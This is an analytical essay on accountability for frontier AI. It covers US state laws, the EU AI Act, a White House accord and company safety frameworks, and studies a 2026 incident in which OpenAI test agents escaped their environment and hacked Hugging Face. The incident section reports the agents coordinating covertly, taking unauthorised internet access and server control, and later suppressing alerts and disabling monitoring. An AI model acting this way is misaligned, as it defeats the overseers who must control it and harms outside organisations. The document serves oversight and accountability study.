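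These laws require companies to disclose little about ordinary harm. A critical safety incident usually involves death or injury, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The coding agent that switched off a hospital's security software and let criminals steal patients' records would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

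When an incident does count, New York's deadline is shorter and harder to evade. The 72 hours can start once the developer has learned facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a leader who has those facts cannot delay the deadline by declining to conclude that one has.

SB 53's whistleblower rules may affect leaders more than its fines do. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A director who receives a warning this way can't claim not to have known, and shareholders could more easily prove that the director consciously ignored a danger, as they must under Delaware's duty of oversight.

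Under California's SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues inside the company. It would not protect a researcher who told an outside evaluator such as METR, even though the evaluator might understand the danger better than any of the permitted recipients.

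New York and Illinois both plan outside checks on developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help New York officials review developers' frameworks. It also reports that the Illinois law, SB 315, is similar to California's but will also require independent audits from the start of 2027. In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

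These requirements could still change. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks the California and New York laws are likely targets. The computing threshold may also become outdated as developers learn to train more capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and can recommend a better one, but legislators would have to adopt it.

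### Hospitals and armies

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies to organisations that use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets a loan or triaging emergency patients. A frontier model falls under these rules if someone builds it into a system for such a purpose. The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to particular people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them enough support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If the system seems dangerous, the organisation must stop using it and tell the supplier.

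This rule is one of the few that require an organisation to choose a specific person. A hospital has to choose someone who knows the system's weaknesses and can overrule it. A policy saying that "clinicians remain responsible" is not enough. The person chosen could still be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, for example a nurse with forty seconds to check each recommendation. The words "authority" and "support" in the rule give that nurse some protection, because a manager who allows only forty seconds has arguably not provided the oversight that the law requires. The hospital would pay any fine, which could be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

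These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts. Until then, a hospital in Europe has to rely on medical law and its own judgement.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target, then letting the weapon select individual targets, so a person need not approve every attack. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

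The directive also puts responsibility on officials above the commander. Most new weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before development and again before the military fields them. This is fairer to the officer in Sparrow's example, who sent out an aircraft that killed surrendering soldiers, because the officials who judged the aircraft predictable enough to use are on record as having done so. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The review probably doesn't cover a language model that only recommends targets to human staff, even if the staff have little time to question its recommendations. And the directive is the department's own policy, so its leaders can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

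### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "Super Intelligence" to "AI". Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and, for OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, rather than Sam Altman.

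The accord describes four layers of checks. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should make sure these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

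The layers resemble the European code's four responsibilities, but the accord omits penalties and the rule that the person who monitors the risks cannot also run research or product. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal weight and states what companies "should" do. Trump called it "morally binding." Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no auditor and there is no agreed method for testing models, so each company can choose its own auditor and much of how its models are tested.

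Trump expected the companies to police one another, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they all save money if the standards are low, and they will set those standards together at regular meetings. Even careful cooperation carries a legal risk. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed competition lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

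The original text had no deadlines, but officials from the president's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by that date to review their compliance.

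Hiring an auditor by December 31 is easy to verify but proves little, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. At Meta and xAI, the founder could replace the directors on an independent committee if the committee became inconvenient. The task force can summon the companies to explain themselves, which is part of what Bovens requires of a forum, but the accord gives it no power to impose consequences.

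State law may indirectly penalize a large developer for breaking the accord. If the developer told the public that it followed the accord when it did not, California might treat this as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The penalty would be for the false claim, so a company that broke the accord but made no public claim to follow it would avoid the penalty.

### Who decides under the companies' own policies

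The companies' safety frameworks come closest to naming the person who makes the final decision. The leading developers have published quite different arrangements.

| Framework | Who makes the final decision | Who advises | Who can object or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff who write the risk reports, and outside reviewers in some cases | The board. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously |
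| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | The chief executive, or someone he chooses | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The board, which can reverse a decision through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) | Internal councils, with no person named | Safety and research teams | No stated way to appeal |

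OpenAI's framework is the clearest about who is in charge, so if a release goes badly, it is easy to tell whose decision it was. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, can reject its advice or decide without it. The weakness is that Altman or executives under him appoint the group's members, who may then have to advise him against a release.

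Anthropic gives a second person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal share in the decision. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took that role in 2024. A co-founder can say no to the chief executive more safely than a junior safety manager could. But a chief science officer also has a large stake in the research, and holding both jobs is close to the combination that the European code tells companies to avoid.

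At Google DeepMind, several councils can review a model that approaches a dangerous level of ability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads the council for the most advanced systems. Councils bring more kinds of expertise to a decision than one executive can. However, the company's framework does not make clear which council makes the final decision or how it votes, so an outsider could not tell whom to hold responsible for a bad approval. This is another case of the problem of many hands, which the framework could easily have prevented.

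*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so for much of the shortfall, companies already have an example to follow.

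The gap was widest on governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks that the company carries it out. The median score there was 20%, but a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, three companies scored 25%, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

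Governance should be the easiest part to improve. A company can appoint a chief risk officer, as banks have done for decades, without any scientific discovery, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of a frontier model. Stelling and colleagues judged only written commitments, so a low score is weaker evidence about what happens inside a company. A developer would score zero for an excellent audit team that its framework never mentions. The scoring also involved judgement and predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

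Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important steps, including a pause in development. This wording is sensible where nobody knows what a future model will need, but SB 53 also encourages it. The law lets California fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a vague promise is nearly impossible to break, so careful lawyers have a reason to remove the details that would make a framework useful. Regulators could correct this by requiring frameworks to include certain details, such as the name or post of whoever makes the final decision.

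### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a policy of this kind. It promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. It separates the steps Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and most of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it were leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

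The company gave several reasons. Its rivals had not made the same promise, and if the more careful developers stopped, the less careful ones would set the pace of development. Tests had also been less decisive than it had hoped and often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. And a single company probably could not provide some of the safeguards in the old policy, such as security strong enough to keep out the best-equipped governments. Kaplan told *TIME* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

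In return, the new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more. The company has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts will review these reports in some circumstances. Regular reports could well be more useful than a promise to pause that depended on a threshold nobody could measure.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness, but the change as a whole worried him. He told *TIME* that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing the risks were falling behind what the models could do. He also feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

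Anthropic's reasons are respectable, but the people who found them convincing were those the promise restrained. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when its leaders have the strongest motive to decide that the promise was a mistake. Anthropic had made a similar change in May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, when it narrowed the security standard for the model so that the standard no longer covered some insiders who might try to steal the model. The remaining promise to delay has a similar weakness, because Anthropic's leaders will judge whether the company is ahead and whether the risk is significant.

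The company at least announced and explained the change, which is much better than quietly breaking the old rule. Stelling and colleagues had found that some developers weakened their commitments without clear justification. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish any important change to its framework within 30 days and explain why it made the change. But California can fine a company only for breaking its current framework, not for replacing it with a weaker one. The European code also requires signatories to explain their changes, but it is stricter because the new framework must match the state of the art and the company still may not release a model whose risks are unacceptable.

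Leaders could make their promises more credible by giving up some of their power to change them. A company could announce any weaker rule six months before it takes effect and keep models already in training under the old rule, so that nobody could rewrite the policy to release a particular model. It could also require the consent of people who do not run the business. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are the obvious candidates, but the policy only requires the board to consult them.

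## What the 2026 OpenAI incident shows about leaders' knowledge

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had a safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety at the time, and some of its staff had noticed warning signs in late May. The incident is a good test of the views on leaders' responsibility because OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of what its staff saw and did, though it has disclosed much less about what its leaders knew.

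### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, many at a time, and left out some of the safeguards in its public products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
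|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not stop the runs |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Agents crashed an internal server, and responders found that they had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, closed the weaknesses they knew of, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
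| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken into its systems | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| July 19–21 | Another alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's own models were the attackers | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| July 23–29 | Staff found one more copy of a related model still running | Shut down the research models and locked away their weights |

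The main break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, so OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

Accounts differ on who discovered this. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement, on July 21, that its own security team had found the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Both versions are incomplete. OpenAI's monitoring did catch agents on July 19, but by then they were breaking into OpenAI's own computers. Staff connected them to the earlier attack the next day, after finding Hugging Face login details and exchanging information with Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion on its side.

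OpenAI's own documents differ in small ways too. The technical report dates the rebuilt server to July 6, but the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the report, gives July 8. The earlier date is probably right, because the post also describes the tests as restarting on the rebuilt server. A difference in wording matters more. OpenAI concedes in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it says they "should have", which comes close to admitting a fault.

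### Rogue agents or poor management

OpenAI says it resumed the tests because the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on July 5 and 6. Responders treated the episode as a damaged server, and their repair happened to erase the message board. They did not ask why agents that were supposed to be isolated had been working together. OpenAI calls the whole incident a rare combination of events and says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

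In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that the incident was a series of ordinary management failures. In their account, people at OpenAI set the goals, chose the safeguards, saw the warnings and kept going. They think describing the agents as "misaligned" or "rogue" helps the company. An investigator who starts by asking why the agents misbehaved is already treating the incident as a strange new problem, which is how a company would like to present it in its defence. They would start with the managers' decisions.

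Others stress how new the agents' behaviour was. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "the first instance of something quite autonomous doing something like that". Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of agents that can design and carry out such an attack.

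These accounts mostly explain different things. The agents' autonomy explains why nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. How OpenAI managed the test explains why the agents were still running in July. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable, because the agents found a new way onto the internet about two days after engineers rebuilt the server to keep them off it. But people could have stopped the test at any time, and when OpenAI decided to, it blocked the test within about a day of the alert.

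Nguyen and colleagues also make the delay look slightly worse than it was. They count 64 days from the first observation to the end of the experiments, but their end date is July 29, when OpenAI shut down the last stray copy of a related model. OpenAI stopped the hacking test itself on July 20, after 55 days. In their entry for June 27, they also write that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages. Those figures come from an outside study of the week of July 7, so they are probably weak evidence of what the on-call staff could have seen in June. Neither point undermines the main argument, since 55 days is still a long time.

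### Whether there was a responsibility gap

Matthias would look for someone who knew enough about how the agents would behave and had enough control over them. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the attack in detail. By July 7, however, staff knew that agents had reached the internet without permission, communicated when they were not supposed to and taken over a server. A careful leader could have recognized a fairly specific danger, that agents would leave the test environment again and misuse other people's computers, and could have kept the test switched off. If blame traces back to an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver, the obvious candidate is the decision to resume the test on July 7.

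Blaming any one person is harder because OpenAI has not shown that anyone knew all of these facts at once. The team in May saw one agent on the message board. The on-call staff in June saw an alert about suspicious activity and traced it to a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like a false alarm. The leaders in July saw a compromised server and, by OpenAI's account, did not know about the message board. Each group has a partial excuse. This is the culpability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, and it came from how the company passed information around rather than from the opacity of the models.

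OpenAI's explanation for the poor communication is plausible. It writes that behaviour like this does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so responding well can require several specialist teams. A security engineer knows how to close a hole in a server, but an alignment researcher might have been more alarmed that the agents were helping one another get through it. It is therefore easier to excuse the individuals, but the people who designed the response process have less excuse, since OpenAI had been warning the public about AI hacking for years.

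Even if every employee had a good excuse, OpenAI owed Hugging Face an explanation and an apology, as Adams's blameless builder owed them to the college. To its credit, it disclosed its part in the attack the day after discovering it. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). That was reasonable three days after the discovery. But more than four months later, OpenAI has still explained its decision to resume only by saying what its leaders failed to notice.

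### What leaders could have found out

Under the "should have known" standard, leaders are judged by whether they made a proper effort to find out. The leaders who handled the July 5 response have the weakest case. The message board was not apparent to them, but responders had described it only eight days earlier, while investigating the same service and the same kind of test. It would have been natural to ask whether anything like this had happened before. Perhaps they did ask and the record was missing or misleading, in which case the fault lies more with whoever managed the records. OpenAI has not said which it was.

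Sam Altman's position is less clear. OpenAI writes that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the full response had begun, after the July 19 alert. It has not disclosed whether Altman or any other senior executive heard about the events of May, June or early July. If nobody told him, the case resembles the warning that stopped two levels below the chief executive, and his responsibility depends on whether he had made sure that such warnings could reach him. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident, so the system was evidently poor. That is not enough to show gross neglect, and far from enough to show the bad faith that Delaware judges look for.

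A leader who failed to ask is responsible for the harm only if asking would have prevented it. In this case, OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run this software on the hacking tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat generous, because engineers improved the software after the incident using what they had learned from it. But leaders could have learned about the message board without better software if they had heard what their own responders found on June 27.

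Some of the other evidence looks stronger in hindsight than it is. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These reports suggest that the July attack was not isolated. But OpenAI discovered some of the incidents only after the attack, when it went back through its records, so they are poor evidence of what anyone knew on July 7. The server that agents had taken over that same week is much better evidence.

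Almost everything the public knows about who knew what comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company asked its outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at July 7 to July 13. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the decisions in May, in June and on July 5 and 6. Nguyen and colleagues add that METR did not assess the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. The outside researchers studied in detail how the agents reasoned, but nobody has done a similar study of the managers.

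According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. This would help explain the agents' behavior, but investigators would also need the messages in which staff discussed whether to stop, and permission to interview the people who wrote them.

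### Whether penalties would have changed a decision

The threat of punishment probably would not have changed the decisions in late May or on June 27. Engineers and on-call staff seem to have made them, and a law aimed at executives would not have applied to those employees. Such a law might have affected the decisions indirectly if executives who feared prosecution had demanded to hear about every escape from a test environment. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the on-call staff could decide that stopping was unnecessary without convincing anyone senior.

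The decision to resume on July 7 is the one that a penalty would have been most likely to change, but not a penalty that depended on further harm. Whoever approved the resumption apparently thought the repairs had solved the problem, and so had little reason to fear such a penalty. A rule could instead have barred restarting a test after agents had broken out until someone independent had reviewed the cause. To know that the rule applied, the manager would have needed to know only that the breakout had happened and that nobody had done the review.

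Existing criminal law is of little use here because OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face, as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hawley and Murphy's proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would be easier to apply. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny having reason to know that they could hack. It would have to argue that an isolated environment with known defects was a reasonable safeguard.

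Harsher penalties might also have delayed the disclosure. Hutchins complained that OpenAI's announcement read like marketing, and said that if he had committed such a crime, his lawyers would have written the press release. But an announcement written by defence lawyers would probably have come later and disclosed less, leaving other companies less time to prepare for similar attacks.

### What the safety committee knew

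In July, after the incident, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. The company has said nothing about the committee's role before the incident. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know whether the committee had any say in the decisions that led to the attack.

The committee may have had no occasion to act. Its best-known power is to delay or halt a release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. The committee's right to approve other safety decisions may cover internal tests. If it does, the directors should say whether they knew about the resumption. If not, the arrangement has a serious gap, because this model caused harm without reaching a customer.

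The committee had another chance to use its authority in August. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the incident, and wrote on August 26 that its largest planned run of one kind remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest frontier training run on August 28. The company may well have had enough evidence by then. The committee could have published a statement of what it had seen and why it agreed, which would have been a simple way to show that the August restart was more careful than the one in July.

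### Who had authority to continue

OpenAI's own staff seem to have been unsure who was responsible for what. The company has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that not everyone understood these things in June. The technical report says that on-call staff "advised" against the need to stop, but it doesn't say whom they advised or who accepted the advice.

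OpenAI's policies may not have required a senior decision either. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain notes that this document largely covers models OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the older Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but the promises about internal use, which mattered most in this case, were mainly in the older one, which is harder to enforce.

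The incident is a good example for critics who think private leaders lack the authority to impose grave risks. Hugging Face had no say in whether the tests should resume, and neither did the owners of accounts on four other services that the agents used. They could not have avoided the risk by declining to buy a product. California similarly argues in its complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments.

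OpenAI can answer that it runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before anyone outside can use it. This is a strong argument against banning the tests, but a weaker one against regulating how companies conduct them. Requiring government approval for releases would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the model. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", which seems to be a mistake.) Even official testing before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could have led to the same accident if the officials had used the same environment. The government permission that would have mattered is a licence for the laboratory itself, with conditions on isolation, monitoring and when a test must stop.

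### Inquiries and lawsuits

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into OpenAI on September 10. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the leadership's decisions "reckless", and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he asked Altman 16 questions. Senators from both parties sent the company separate queries. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of states, while California, Alabama, Montana and Florida are each pursuing the company separately.

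California has gone furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, suing OpenAI's nonprofit and its company on November 16 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta rejects the description of the attack as rogue AI and calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of messages to outsiders. If the allegation about the subpoenas is right, the state still lacks the internal messages that would show who decided to continue.

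OpenAI says it has published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson complained that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But when the whole industry knows about a danger, that is a reason to stop a test sooner.

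The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. More importantly, the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of this.

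In November, four nonprofits filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing this incident and others. In that suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against organisations only.

Hugging Face, the main victim, decided not to sue. Its CEO, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This request probably got useful technical information to defenders faster than a lawsuit would have. But a lawsuit could have let Hugging Face demand internal documents and question OpenAI's managers under oath.

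### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has also isolated its test environments more strictly and is building systems that would end a run automatically if nobody responded.

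California alleges that the new controls failed an early test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's claim that on September 20 an agent left its environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If the alert was in the most severe class, that was four times as long as the new rule allows. The episode seems to have done far less harm than the July attack, but it matters because after July OpenAI's leaders could no longer say they did not understand what such a breakout meant.

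In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It deserves some credit for disclosing this, but the new arrangements depend heavily on alerts. By the time of the suit, it had made public 27 of the more than 80 incidents it had acknowledged to the state. Not all of these were successful attacks, and OpenAI may have good security reasons to withhold some details. But outsiders need at least a short description of each incident to tell whether managers are now stopping tests sooner.

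### Whether anyone has been held to account

No individual is known to have lost a job, paid a fine or faced a charge over the decisions to keep the tests running. OpenAI has identified the people involved only by their roles, and it has not announced any discipline. It says it dismissed the three safety researchers in October for other reasons.

Altman has come closest to being held personally responsible. Hawley addressed his questions to Altman, and Alabama's attorney general named him alongside the company when announcing an investigation. Altman is also a defendant in a Florida lawsuit, but the state filed it in June, before the attack, and it concerns the dangers of ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

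California could still pursue individuals, because its complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that this standard device lets the state add others as the case develops. To add a manager, the state would first have to find out who approved the resumption on July 7 and what that person had heard about June 27.
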